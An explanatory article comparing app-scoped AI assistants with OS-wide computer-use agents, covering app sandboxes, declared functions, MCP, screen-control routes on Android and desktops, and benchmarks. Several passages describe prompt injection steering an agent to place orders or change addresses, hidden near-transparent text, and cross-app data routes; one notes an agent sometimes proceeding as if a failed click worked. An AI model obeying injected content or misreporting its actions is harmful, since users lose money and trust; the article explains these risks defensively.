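# Application-scoped assistants versus operating-system-wide computer-use agents

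## The two kinds of assistant and how operating systems keep apps apart

An AI assistant on a phone or computer turns a request in ordinary language into actions in software. Assistants differ in how much of the device they can act on. An *application-scoped assistant* can use only one app's functions, or functions that apps have declared for it. An *OS-wide agent* reads the screen and sends taps and keystrokes to any app, much as a person would. (OS stands for operating system, the software, such as Windows, macOS, Android or iOS, that runs a device's programs.)

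Older voice assistants were of the narrow kind, with tasks such as playing a song or reporting the weather. Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* (2025) describes them as "usually quite constrained" and contrasts them with an assistant that could book a table at a tapas restaurant and invite a book club. Such an assistant would need access to messages, contacts, a calendar and the user's location, which devices currently keep in separate "buckets".

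Between the narrowest and the broadest assistant lie two intermediate designs, so there are four to tell apart:

- An assistant inside one app works on that app's content with that app's features. A writing helper in an email program is an example.
- An assistant that calls declared functions can work across several apps. A *declared function* is an action with named inputs and outputs that an app publishes for assistants to call. In Google's *The Intelligent OS* the example is a request for cat pictures from Samsung Gallery: Gemini, Google's assistant, calls a function that the gallery app offers and shows the photos it returns.
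- A *browser agent* operates websites inside a browser, using the accounts logged in there.
- An OS-wide agent operates everything. Researchers usually say "computer-use agent", and Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026), in *TClone*, describe such agents as taking in screenshots or terminal output and producing mouse clicks, keystrokes and shell commands.

The first two are application-scoped. A browser agent does not fit neatly into either kind. It stays inside one application, but that application may be logged in to the user's bank, email and shopping accounts.

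### The app sandbox and permissions

Phone operating systems run each app in an *app sandbox*, which separates its files and memory from those of other apps. Android adapts the user IDs that Unix systems have long used to keep one person's files from another. It gives each app its own user ID and process, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) enforces the separation. If an app tries to read another's data, or to dial the phone without permission, the attempt fails because its user ID lacks the right. On a properly configured device, an attacker generally has to compromise the kernel to escape the sandbox, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*. Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* describes a similar arrangement on the iPhone. Each third-party app gets a home directory at a random location and can reach information outside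 it only through services that iOS provides.

A *permission*, granted by the user or the system, lets an app do something its sandbox otherwise forbids, such as reading the user's contacts. Grants can be broad or narrow. For example, Android's contacts picker gives an app only the contact the user selects, so the app doesn't need access to the whole address book.

Android's designers built these mechanisms around what Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues (2019), in *The Android Platform Security Model*, call multi-party consent, the rule that an action goes ahead only if the user, the developer and the platform all agree. For example, when a user shares a photo between apps, the user picks the receiving app in the share menu, the two apps' developers have built ways to send and accept the photo, and Android makes sure that nothing else crosses with it. Mayrhofer and colleagues argue that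 this also protects users from their own mistakes. If no app holds the user's full powers, nobody can trick the user into letting one app take the data of all the others.

Desktop systems, by contrast, separate users from one another but do much less to separate one user's programs. A program traditionally runs as the logged-in user and can open whatever that user can open, which is convenient when an editor, a backup tool and an email program all need the same folder. It also means that malicious software often does not have to get past any security boundary. Mayrhofer and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which encrypts the user's documents by rewriting files that the user's account is allowed to change. Desktop sandboxes exist but are applied less consistently. Apple requires third-party apps to be sandboxed on its phones and tablets but has no such blanket rule on the Mac, according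 to the developer guide *Sandboxing on macOS*.

Mayrhofer and colleagues say the threats Android must withstand include apps that read other apps' screens and apps that inject input into them. An OS-wide agent works by doing both. It differs from spyware in that the user wants it there, which a kernel cannot check. Android already had an official exception for accessibility services, interfaces that let assistive software, such as a screen reader for blind users, read and operate other apps. These services require the user's consent, but other kinds of apps abused them anyway, and Google tightened the rules.

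### Sessions, ambient authority and prompt injection

After a user logs in, a website stores a cookie, a small piece of data, in the browser and accepts later requests that carry it, so the user does not have to enter the password each time. This logged-in state is called a *session*, and apps keep sessions too. Anyone who holds a session can act as the user without the password. This is why OpenAI, when it retired Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent, told users in *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* not to share cookie or session files with other people.

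*Ambient authority* is the power a program gets from the account it runs in, rather than from permissions granted for its task. Huang and colleagues measured how much of this power goes unused on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The unrestricted machine exposed more than 100,000 files and over 400 system calls (requests a program can make of the kernel), but agents and humans doing the tasks used roughly a quarter of the system calls and orders of magnitude fewer files. A file count is a crude measure, since one file of saved logins can matter more than every system file on the disk. Huang and colleagues say an agent on a real desktop typically inherits browser cookies, API tokens, the SSH keys that open remote servers, and access to internal services.

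*Prompt injection* is text or an image that an AI reads as content and then follows as instructions. A language model reads the user's request and the words on a web page as one stream, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which words carry the user's authority. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, the help page for Gemini's screen control, warns that a malicious instruction inside an app could lead the agent to place an order without confirmation or change a delivery address. An agent that an attacker steers this way is a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. Google's *Chrome Security* still calls prompt injection an "open challenge".

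### One request in four designs

Suppose a friend sends a user a restaurant's address in a chat, and the user asks an assistant to book a car there and reply with the arrival time. The address has to get from the chat app to the ride app, and the arrival time has to get back, but on a phone the sandbox isolates the two apps from each other.

*An assistant inside the chat app* sees the conversation, or as much of it as the app's maker passes to the model. It can pick out the address and draft a reply, but it cannot book the car, because the ride app's account is in another sandbox that the chat app has no permission to enter. At best it can offer a link that opens the ride app, where the user books the car. This limit comes from where the assistant runs and has little to do with the model's ability. For example, according to Google's help page for using WhatsApp with Gemini, the Gemini app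 on an Android phone can send WhatsApp messages, but Gemini inside Google Messages, Google's own texting app, cannot.

*An assistant that calls declared functions* sees what those functions return and can do what they allow, so its abilities depend on what each developer chose to publish and can have odd gaps. Gemini, for example, can send a WhatsApp message but cannot read the message history. It can read the friend's message only from the phone's notifications, through a separate connection. A user who has already cleared the notification will probably have to paste in the address.

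Siri does better at this step, at least on paper. Apple (2026) announced a new version that can find a restaurant recommendation a friend sent in a message, which is nearly the first half of this example. For Siri to search other companies' apps, their developers must first connect them to Spotlight, Apple's search index. According to Apple's *What's new in iOS 27*, apps offer their actions to Siri through a framework called App Intents. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a thread on Apple's forum, a developer reports that Apple engineers said Siri can act only through actions that fit Apple's published templates. If that is right, Siri can't book a ride through an app whose booking step fits no template. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* describes Android's counterpart, AppFunctions, as an experimental feature open to a limited number of apps. So an assistant of this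 design may well find the address but be unable to book the car.

*A browser agent* sees web pages and can click and type in them. It can do the whole errand if the chat service has a web version, the ride company takes bookings on its site, and the user is logged in to both. It can't reach a chat that exists only in a phone app. The most common interruption is a login. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes an agent that pauses at a login and asks the user to take over the browser, and the system captures no screenshots until the user hands control back. The cookies persist, so the user may still be logged in to the ride account at the next request.

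According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, the agent in Atlas could use logged-in sites but could not touch other apps or the computer's files. It also had a logged-out mode that ignored existing cookies. That mode removed most of the danger, but it was no use for this errand because both the chat and the ride account need a login. Google has taken a middle course in Chrome, where it is working to confine the agent to sites relevant to the task, which would be two sites for this errand.

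*An OS-wide agent* opens the chat, reads the address, switches to the ride app, types the address in, books, reads the arrival time and goes back to the chat to type the reply. Neither developer has to publish anything. The sandbox is still in force, and on a phone the agent never opens the ride app's private files. It doesn't need them, because each app displays its contents on the screen and accepts input there. The agent carries information between the apps this way, as the user would by hand.

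On the way, the agent also reads whatever else is on the screen, perhaps the rest of the conversation and the ride app's list of recent destinations. It could open the banking app just as easily. The sandbox doesn't prevent this, so any restriction has to come from an operating system rule, a confirmation step added by the agent's maker, or an app that refuses automated input.

### Which apps an agent reaches, and how it acts in them

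Among the products on sale, an assistant's use of declared functions or screen control does not determine whether its reach is narrow or covers the whole device.

Gemini's screen automation on Android works like an OS-wide agent. It opens apps on a virtual display, analyses screenshots and simulates taps, but it works only within set limits. Google's *Android Computer Control* documents the underlying framework, which serves only assistants that the phone's manufacturer has preinstalled. The user must approve the apps in a system dialog, and one session can cover at most six. Google also keeps a list of eligible apps on its servers. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found 114 apps on the list for stable Android 17 in November 2026, and 20 more on a test version. The list included the Indian delivery service Zomato but not its rival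 Swiggy. When Siddiqui asked for a meal from Zomato, Gemini found the restaurant, chose the portion size, filled the cart and left the payment to the user.

ChatGPT, by contrast, reaches the apps in its directory only through functions their developers declare, yet *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) counted 888 such apps by May 2026. This total is not strictly comparable with the Android one, because a user must connect each ChatGPT app and must have each Android app installed. Still, the two totals show that the method of access sets neither a minimum nor a maximum on the number of apps an assistant can reach.

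| Assistant | What it can reach | How it acts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with connected apps | Apps in OpenAI's directory that the user has connected | Declared functions |
| Gemini screen automation | Apps on Google's list that the user has approved | Screenshots and simulated taps |
| Browser agent | Websites, including those with an open session | Clicks and typing in web pages |
| OS-wide agent on a desktop | Any program the user's account can run | Screen, mouse and keyboard, often files and shell commands too |

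An assistant can mix these methods within a single errand. Google says that Gemini uses a declared connection where one can do the job, and that screen automation does not work on apps that have such a connection available. WhatsApp has one, so Gemini cannot use screen automation to look up the friend's old message, and WhatsApp's declared functions do not let it read the history either. Uber and Lyft were among the first six apps open to screen automation. On a supported phone, Gemini would probably handle the restaurant request by taking the address from a notification or the user, working through the ride app's screens, waiting for the user to confirm the booking, and sending the reply through WhatsApp's declared function. Siri can read the screen to answer a question about what is there, but it acts through the actions apps have declared.

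The choice of method determines how much control the developer has. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* says that developers are "fully in control" when they publish functions, but that the preinstalled assistant is in control with Computer Control, which requires no code changes in the target app. Declared functions involve all three parties to the multi-party consent rule (the user, the platform and the developer), while screen control can start with the agreement of the user and the platform, without any action by the developer.

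However, declared functions preserve only part of the old separation between apps. Wang and colleagues point out that all the apps a user invokes in one ChatGPT conversation share a single context, the running text the model works from, without the kind of isolation that Android, iOS and desktop systems provide. In their example, a user finds a flight with one app and then asks the model to add the departure to a calendar app. The model can do this only because the first app's output is in its context when it calls the second. In the restaurant errand, the friend's message and the ride app's data also end up in the same context, whether they arrive as function results or as screenshots.

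## Assistants that call functions an app has declared

An assistant that books a car through a declared function passes the ride app a few values. The app makes the booking much as it would if the user had tapped its own button, then returns a short answer. The assistant never opens the app's screens or files. Android does this through AppFunctions and Apple through App Intents. Assistants that run mainly on a company's servers, such as ChatGPT, use connectors, most of which follow a standard called the Model Context Protocol.

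### One call on Android

The developer writes a function and describes it. A ride app could declare its booking step like this (the function is invented, the format is Google's):

```kotlin
/**
 * Books a car to an address and returns the booking.
 *
 * @param destination Street address where the ride ends.
 * @param pickupTime When the car should come. Leave out for "now".
 * @param passengers Number of people riding.
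 */
@AppFunctionDeclaration(isDescribedByKDoc = true)
suspend fun bookRide(
    destination: String,
    pickupTime: LocalDateTime? = null,
    passengers: Int
): Booking
```

`String` means text, `LocalDateTime` a date and time, and `Int` a whole number. The question mark shows that the caller may leave that input out. `Booking` is a record that the developer defines, perhaps with a price, an arrival time and a booking number. The assistant's language model is not given the code that does the booking. It uses the comment at the top to work out when the function applies and what belongs in each input.

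Suppose the user asks for a car for two to 14 Mill Street at seven.

1. Before any of this, when the developer built the app, Google's software library turned the declaration into an XML file, a machine-readable list of the app's functions. Android reads that file when the user installs or updates the app and adds the functions to an index on the phone.
2. The assistant searches the index, for which it needs a permission called EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS. Its model compares the descriptions with the request, picks `bookRide` and fills in the address, the time and the number of passengers.
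3. The assistant sends the call to Android, which stands between it and the ride app. According to an analysis of Android's source code by utzcoz, Android checks that the caller is the app it claims to be, that the employer's policy allows the call if the phone is a managed one, that the caller has access to this particular app, and that the function is switched on. If a check fails, the assistant gets an error and the function never runs.
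4. Android wakes the ride app if necessary, and the function runs in the ride app's own process. It uses the session the user already has with the ride company, so the assistant needs no password or cookie.
5. The ride app returns a `Booking` or an error, and Android hands it to the assistant. Android also records which assistant called which app, when, and for how long, and keeps the record for seven days.

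Only some software can take the second step. Android Authority's *Android 16 could give Gemini the power over apps Assistant never got* (2024) reported that the permission would go only to the preinstalled app that held the phone's assistant role, which on new phones meant Gemini. A later change to the code, visible in a copy kept by the e Foundation, extended the permission to privileged system apps, which are built into the phone's software. An assistant downloaded from the app store doesn't qualify.

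The ride app's developer has less control over callers. Google's reference page for *android.app.appfunctions* recommends that a function behave the same for every caller, and from Android 17 the system no longer passes on the caller's name. A developer can set the access level a function requires or switch the function off, but cannot accept calls from Gemini while refusing them from a rival. This prevents favouritism, but it also means that a developer who distrusts one particular assistant has to rely on Google or the user to keep it out.

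By default, Android doesn't ask the user to confirm before an assistant books a car through a ride app. According to Google's *AppFunctionManager*, Android gives callers "always allow" access when it installs an app, unless the developer has marked the app as supporting "runtime user control". The user can restrict or block the access later in the settings. Google plans to stop honouring the developer's choice in a future version, which probably means that user control will then apply to every app. For now, any request to confirm a booking has to come from the assistant or the ride app. The ride app's function could, for instance, return a link to the app's confirmation screen instead of completing the booking.

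An app needs no permission to call its own functions, so the same declarations can drive an assistant inside a single app. O'Reilly (2026), in *An on-device agent for BikeShare using the ML Kit GenAI agent API*, added a chat to a sample app that lists shared bicycles. Gemini Nano, Google's small model that runs on the phone, answers questions in the chat by calling the app's three functions. One of them, `listStations`, takes a network such as "citi-bike-nyc", a sort order and a limit, so the model can request the five New York stations with the most free bikes. Most of O'Reilly's instructions to the model cover when to call each function, and one forbids it to guess latitude and longitude. Android can reject a word where a number belongs, but this check doesn't catch a guessed latitude, because the guess is also a number.

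### Apple's App Intents

On the iPhone, a developer describes an action as an *intent* with typed inputs, and the app's content, such as messages or playlists, as *entities*. The action again runs in the app's own code. The larger difference is that Android's assistant interprets an action from whatever description the developer wrote, while for the new Siri the developer fits the action to an App Schema. This is a template Apple has written for one kind of action, such as sending a message. *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* (Niemeyer, 2026), a talk for developers by an Apple engineer, presents these templates as the way to bring an app's actions to Siri. ArcTouch, an agency that builds apps, compares them to a dictionary built into Siri and calls Google's approach looser.

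With a template, Siri should treat "send" the same way in every messaging app, and Apple can decide once which actions Siri should confirm with the user first. Templates put apps at a disadvantage if they do something Apple didn't foresee. In *Does Siri AI work with app Intents that don't fit any Schemas?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, someone asks whether developers can define their own schema. Another participant says no and complains that Apple has been coy about it.

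A reply in another thread, *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence*, recommends App Shortcuts where no schema fits, and explains that an app can make up to ten intents available to Siri this way. This qualifies the other developer's report that Siri can act only through Apple's templates. For example, a ride app with no matching template could make booking one of its ten. But App Shortcuts respond to phrases that the developer has written beforehand, so "book a ride" with the app's name is more likely to work than "get me to the place Anna mentioned".

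Apple's system software calls the function, whether the request starts in Siri, search or the Shortcuts app. The developer can require the user to confirm an intent's action or unlock the phone first.

### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

A *connector* links an assistant to an online service. Most new connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic, the maker of the Claude assistant, introduced MCP in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The service runs a program called an MCP server, which publishes declared functions as "tools". The assistant's maker builds the other end, the *host*. Without a standard, every pairing of assistant and service needs its own connector (AI Engineer, *Model Context Protocol*), so ten assistants and a hundred services would need a thousand connectors, compared with ten hosts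 and a hundred servers under MCP.

For the ride errand, the booking function would run on the ride company's server, so the user wouldn't need the app and could use the same connector from a laptop. The connector couldn't reach anything that exists only on the phone, though, such as photos the user has never uploaded. Google draws the same contrast in its overview of AppFunctions, which work with the app's state on the device without a network round trip.

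An assistant usually gets permission to call an app's functions through a login. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, MCP supports OAuth, a standard in which the user logs in on the service's own page and the service issues the assistant a token. The token can be limited to certain actions, and the user can cancel it without changing a password. OAuth is optional in MCP and applies only to remote servers. An MCP server can also run on the user's own computer, where it starts with the same permissions as the user's account. MCP's *roots* feature, now deprecated, was for naming the folders a server should work in, but IntuitionLabs describes it as advice to the server rather than access control.

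The July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own interpretation of the request. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call and that the application show which tools the model has. The protocol does not prescribe how users interact with tools, and in practice the company behind the assistant decides which calls need the user's approval.

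| System | Who decides what is exposed | Who may call | Where the user confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppFunctions | The app's developer | Built-in system apps with the permission | In settings; for a single action, in the assistant or the app if either asks |
| App Intents with Siri | The developer, mostly within Apple's templates | Apple's system software | In Siri or the app, where the intent calls for it |
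| MCP connectors | The service that runs the server | Assistants the user has connected | When connecting; for a single call, if the assistant's maker asks |

### What the returned data limits

In all three systems, the only information the assistant gets from the app is what the function returns. After calling `bookRide`, it has a price and an arrival time. It doesn't see the recent destinations that an OS-wide agent would encounter while navigating the ride app's screens. It also can't change the account's phone number unless the developer has published a function for that.

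How much this limits the assistant depends on the function. Google's overview gives the example of an email app whose search function takes some words and returns a list of matching summaries. A search for Lisa's noodle recipe might return three emails from Lisa, two of them about something else. The function's definition doesn't stop the assistant from searching next for "bank" or "diagnosis". The app still decides what each search returns, but a broad enough search function comes close to giving the assistant access to the whole mailbox. An Android function can also return temporary access to a file, such as a photo.

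Calling a function also sends data to the app. A ride app, for example, needs the address. An MCP server receives whatever the model writes into the inputs, which may be more than the task required, and the user may never see what was sent.

The larger gap is the shared context that Wang and colleagues described in ChatGPT, which also exists on Android. In Google's example, the user asks for the ingredients in Lisa's recipe to be added to a shopping list. The email app returns the text, and the model picks out the noodles and spring onions and sends them to the shopping-list app. Neither app has gained permission to read the other, and each of the two calls Android approved was unobjectionable. But text from the mailbox has ended up in another company's app, and none of the checks in step 3 covers where an input's contents came from.

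Android's share menu makes the user pick the receiving app each time. When users connect apps to an assistant, they approve each app once, which also lets the assistant move data between any two of them. If every app can both return and accept data, two apps allow two routes (one in each direction) and ten apps allow ninety. An attacker who can put text into one app can try to use these routes to make the assistant act in another.

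### Coverage

The design's main weakness is that it works only with apps whose developers have declared functions. Google built Gemini's earlier extensions itself, connecting the assistant to services one at a time. Android Authority's 2024 article argued that this couldn't scale because there were far too many apps and many had no public interface to connect to. AppFunctions leaves the work to app developers, and the article concluded that its success would depend on whether they adopted it.

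After two years, adoption is still small. Google's *appfunctions* (2026), the release notes for the library that developers use, lists a first release candidate on 4 November 2026 and no stable version. Google has not said how many apps offer AppFunctions to Gemini, and in May it described the integration as a private preview with trusted testers. In February, it wrote that Gemini could already use calendar, notes and task apps on phones from several manufacturers, as well as Samsung's gallery.

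Other kinds of connection are further along. *Google opens the floodgates for more connected apps in Gemini and Search* (Rao, 2026) reported more than 50 connected apps in October, including the restaurant-booking service OpenTable. Google was opening the programme to more developers, at first only in the United States. ChatGPT's directory is much larger, with 888 apps in May. MCP's software kits had nearly half a billion downloads a month in July, according to IntuitionLabs, but automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so the figure is a poor guide to how many services have a connector.

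Even 888 is a tiny share of the apps in a phone's store, though most people use only a few dozen. More importantly, an errand works only if every app it needs has joined. If 60% of the apps a user relies on had joined, independently of one another, all three apps needed for an errand would have joined only about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The true figure would be lower, because each app must also have published the particular function the errand requires.

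Developers have reasons besides the effort not to declare functions. Android Authority's *Here's how Google is quietly reimagining how you use your Android phone* warns that apps could become background utilities. If users stop caring which service completes a task, a company has less reason to build a distinctive app, and a shop that earns money from suggestions on its own screens loses the chance to show them. The article also raises the concern that Gemini could pick the wrong contact or buy the wrong thing with no manual check at each step. A developer might reasonably not want to handle the resulting complaints.

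Developers also have reasons to declare functions. If only one of two rival ride services has a booking function, an assistant can complete the request there and never mention the other. On Android, the assistant may still operate the screens of an app that declares no functions, because Computer Control serves as a fallback. Siddiqui reports that Computer Control grew from six apps in March 2026 to more than 40 in July. Publishing a few narrow functions may even keep Gemini out of the rest of an app, as seems to have happened with WhatsApp's message history.

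## Agents that read the screen and operate any app

An OS-wide agent can use an app that declares no functions, because the app still draws its text and buttons on the screen and responds to taps. The agent works in a loop: a program captures the screen, a model chooses an action, the program carries it out, and a new capture shows the result.

### The observe-and-act loop

Suppose the user with the restaurant errand is at a laptop and needs to enter the destination in the ride company's app. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, describes how Claude would do this. Claude interacts with the laptop only by exchanging messages with a program there, which does all the screen capturing and clicking.

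1. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of 17 actions it can request, such as taking a screenshot, clicking, scrolling, typing, pressing a key or zooming in on part of the screen.
2. The model requests a screenshot, and the program sends an image of the full display.
3. The model locates the destination box and replies with one or more actions: a left click at [512, 300], typing "14 Mill Street", then another screenshot. The two numbers count pixels from the left and top edges of the image.
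4. The program carries out the actions in order and reports on each. If one fails, it skips the rest.
5. The model examines the new screenshot, then either requests more actions or ends with an answer to the user.

Step 4 doesn't register a failure when a click lands in the wrong place, because the program reports only that it clicked. The mistake is detected in step 5, if at all. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes continues as if an action had worked, and suggests instructing the model to check a screenshot after every step.

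Clicks can also miss because the program often has to shrink the screenshot before sending it. Anthropic's sample code limits the longer side to 1,568 pixels and the whole image to 1.15 million pixels. A laptop screen of 1,512 × 982 pixels has about 1.48 million, so the program multiplies each side by √(1.15 / 1.48), or about 0.88, and sends an image of 1,330 × 864. It must then divide the model's coordinates by 0.88 before clicking. If the developer forgets this step, a click meant for a button 1,300 pixels across the image lands about 177 pixels too far left on the real screen. Shrinking also blurs small text, which is why the zoom action exists.

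Sending several actions at once saves time, since each exchange with the model is slow. OpenAI goes further and recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts, which can include loops and conditions, to operate the interface. With both methods, the model looks at the screen less often. A person may also have less chance to intervene, since a single batch could enter the address and press "Book". Anthropic therefore tells developers who want a person to confirm important actions to put the check before each action rather than before each reply from the model.

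The screen can also change between the screenshot and the click. OpenAI's sample program lets the model click only one control on a parcel-pickup page. The program checks the control's position when the model requests the click and again just before clicking, in case the page has moved. Android's Computer Control, the framework behind Gemini's screen automation, signals the agent when an app's screen has settled and restarts the wait with each new tap, according to *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*, a chapter of an online guide to Android's source code.

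### What the model receives

At each turn the model receives the whole exchange so far, including the request, its own earlier actions and the earlier screenshots. Anthropic says a screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens (the small units into which a model divides its input), so thirty use roughly 30,000 to 54,000. Developers can delete old screenshots, but Anthropic advises against this with its newest models. A private message that appeared in the third screenshot may therefore still be in the model's input at the thirtieth.

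Claude can also operate the user's own computer through Cowork, part of its desktop app. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* warns that Claude can see anything visible on the screen or in the apps the user has approved, including other people's private information. It recommends closing sensitive files first. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) criticize phone agents more broadly in *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*. They argue that an agent needs to see the entire screen to book a ticket, so it exposes message notifications or a banking app in the background to the model.

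Some agents capture the full display, while others capture less. OpenAI's desktop agent, for example, can see only the apps the user allows. But even a single window shows a lot of information the task doesn't need, such as a ride app's list of recent destinations.

The alternative to a screenshot is an *interface tree*, a structured list of the elements on the screen, which operating systems provide mainly for screen readers. OpenAI's sample browser agent receives a page in a similar form, as text with a short list of elements. In the sample, these are a text box labelled "Name" and a button labelled "Create badge". The model responds with actions to type "Mira" into the text box and click the button, without needing coordinates.

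An accessibility tree gives the exact text, so the model can't misread a house number, and an action aimed at a listed element doesn't miss by a few pixels. But the tree's quality depends on the app's developer. An icon without a label becomes a nameless button, and a map or game that draws its own graphics may appear as one blank element. Screenshots work for anything a person can see, but they can also contain things a person would overlook, such as nearly transparent text, which attackers can exploit. Trees aren't inherently more private than screenshots, since they also list the text of unrelated elements.

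Many agents combine screenshots with the interface tree. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes phone agents that draw numbered boxes around the buttons in a screenshot so that the model can reply "tap element 3". Of the five open-source agents tested, four relied on screenshots, and the fifth, MobA, also read the tree.

### Why apps accept the agent's input

The touchscreen reports each touch to the operating system, not directly to the app. The operating system finds the window under the finger and sends it an *event*, a small record of where and when the touch happened. If the touch is inside the "Book" button, the ride app runs its booking code.

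When an agent injects a tap, the operating system delivers the same kind of event as when a person taps the screen. With Computer Control, the agent's software can set the tap's position, time, pressure and contact area. If the tap books a ride, the app sends the booking to its company's server using the user's existing session, and the server records it as the user's. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the help page for the computer-use feature in its coding agent Codex, says that websites may treat the agent's clicks and form submissions as coming from the user's account.

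Zou and colleagues conclude that apps cannot tell whether an input came from a person or an agent, because phone operating systems have no standard way for an agent to identify itself. This is true if an app looks only at the input event, but it can also check for indirect signs, such as a running accessibility service, and many apps already do so to catch malware. Zou and colleagues note that these checks can't separate a legitimate agent from malware, so an app must either weaken them or block legitimate agents along with the malware.

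Because the agent needs only the interface that people use, it can operate an app last updated years before such agents existed. However, there is no guarantee that the interface will stay the same. A developer has some reason to keep a published booking function stable, but can move a button at any time.

### Routes on Android

An ordinary Android app can't see other apps' screens or tap on them. An agent can gain these abilities in four main ways.

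The Android Debug Bridge, or ADB, lets developers control a phone from a computer over a cable or Wi-Fi once the user has switched on debugging. The agent runs on the computer, where it can fetch screenshots and the interface tree, open apps, and send commands such as `input tap 540 1600`. All five agents that Zhang and colleagues tested work this way, including AppAgent and Open-AutoGLM. In one of their example tasks, the user asks for the timetable of the Nozomi 1 train from Tokyo to Osaka. The computer fetches a screenshot from the phone, sends it to a model, turns the reply into a tap and repeats the process.

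ADB requires no agreement with the phone's manufacturer, which probably explains its popularity with researchers. It is impractical for most people, because few keep a computer attached to their phone. It also grants far more access than a timetable search needs. A program using ADB can install apps and copy files from the phone's shared storage, though on an ordinary phone it can't read other apps' private files.

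An accessibility service runs on the phone itself. The user turns it on once in the settings, and that permission can cover every app. Android then notifies the service when the screen changes, supplies the interface tree, and lets the service press elements, fill in text fields, swipe and go back. Since Android 11, a service can also take screenshots. The service can trigger a button's action directly, without simulating a touch, which helps blind users who can't aim at a button and agents that have much the same difficulty.

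The third route is INJECT_EVENTS, a system-level permission that lets a program send simulated touches to any window, not only its own. Android reserves the permission for software signed with the system's key. The phone's manufacturer controls that key, so an app from the store can't get the permission even if the user is willing. ADB's command shell also has the permission, which is why `input tap` works. Capturing the screen requires a separate privilege. Zou and colleagues describe two assistants with this kind of system-level access, Honor's YOYO and ByteDance's Doubao. Doubao used INJECT_EVENTS on a phone sold with the assistant built in.

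In Computer Control, Google's own route, Android creates a separate virtual display for the agent, along with a virtual touchscreen and keyboard, according to *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*. The agent receives screenshots and the interface tree of this display, and it can enter text directly into a field without simulating key presses. Meanwhile, the user can keep using the phone, or open a live mirror of the virtual display and touch it to step in. Notifications that pop up on the user's own screen should not appear in the agent's screenshots. The assistant needs both the user's approval and the ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL permission.

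These routes overlap. In Zou and colleagues' tests, Doubao also opened apps on a virtual display, so it could use its system privileges without taking over the user's screen.

### Routes on desktop computers

On a Mac, an agent needs separate permissions to see the screen and to act on it. OpenAI tells Codex users to grant Screen Recording so that the agent can see an app, and Accessibility so that it can click, type and navigate. The ChatGPT desktop app needs the same two permissions for OpenAI's Computer Use plugin. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, also lists Event Posting, which allows it to send simulated input.

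Apple requires users to grant accessibility access by hand in the system settings. According to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*, accessibility and automation could otherwise get around other protections. For example, a program that can't open the user's mail folder could click through the Mail app instead. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* that a test version of macOS 27.3 divides the device-control permission in two.

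The permissions allow different designs. In April 2026, MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* credited Codex's performance to its use of the Mac's interface tree, which covers any open app. Most rivals, including Claude, relied on screen recording and AppleScript, a language for sending commands to Mac programs. On macOS 15 or later, Claude now works in background windows by default, without moving the pointer. This is convenient, but the user may not be watching when the agent presses a button.

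Windows has traditionally let an ordinary program capture the screen and send clicks and keystrokes to any program that runs with the same or lower privileges, without asking for permission. Claude's computer use is available on Windows, and so is Codex's, according to Windows Report's *Codex App Users in Europe Get Computer Use*.

Both companies ask the user to approve each app before the agent uses it, but they enforce this in their own software. Anthropic says no sandbox separates Claude from the user's applications. If Claude clicks a link in an approved email program, the link may open in Chrome even though the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the window from opening.

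| Route | Who has to agree | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Android Debug Bridge | The user, who switches on debugging and connects a computer | Research agents such as AppAgent and Open-AutoGLM |
| Android accessibility service | The user, in the settings | Screen readers and some research agents |
| System-level input on Android, such as INJECT_EVENTS | The phone's manufacturer | Doubao, Honor's YOYO |
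| Virtual display through Computer Control | The manufacturer and the user | Gemini |
| macOS Screen Recording and Accessibility | The user, in the settings | Claude, ChatGPT, Codex, OpenClaw |
| Windows screen capture and simulated input | Traditionally nobody beyond the user who runs the program | Claude, Codex |

In Cowork, Claude uses a connector if there is one, then a browser, and operates the desktop only as a last resort, because clicking through an app is slower. For example, fetching Slack messages through a connector takes seconds, while clicking through Slack takes much longer.

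The available routes also affect what one company can offer on different devices. ChatGPT can operate desktop programs on a Mac. But as the default assistant on an Android phone, it was still limited to voice conversations and text answers in late November 2026, according to *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini’s job on Android* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, 2026). Mehta and AssembleDebug found unreleased code for reading the screen, placing calls, sending texts and controlling music. None of the features they describe involves tapping through another app.

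## Task success and errors under each design

A fast connector is little use if the assistant does the task incorrectly. To measure how often agents succeed, researchers use *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks that different agents attempt under similar conditions.

### Finishing tasks through the screen

OSWorld, the best-known benchmark for desktop agents, has 369 tasks in nine applications, including Chrome, the LibreOffice programs and the image editor GIMP. The agent gets a working desktop and an instruction, for example to copy a spreadsheet's "Revenue" column into a new sheet. A program then checks whether the new sheet exists and is correct. The median task takes a person about two minutes, and agents take about 30 steps on average.

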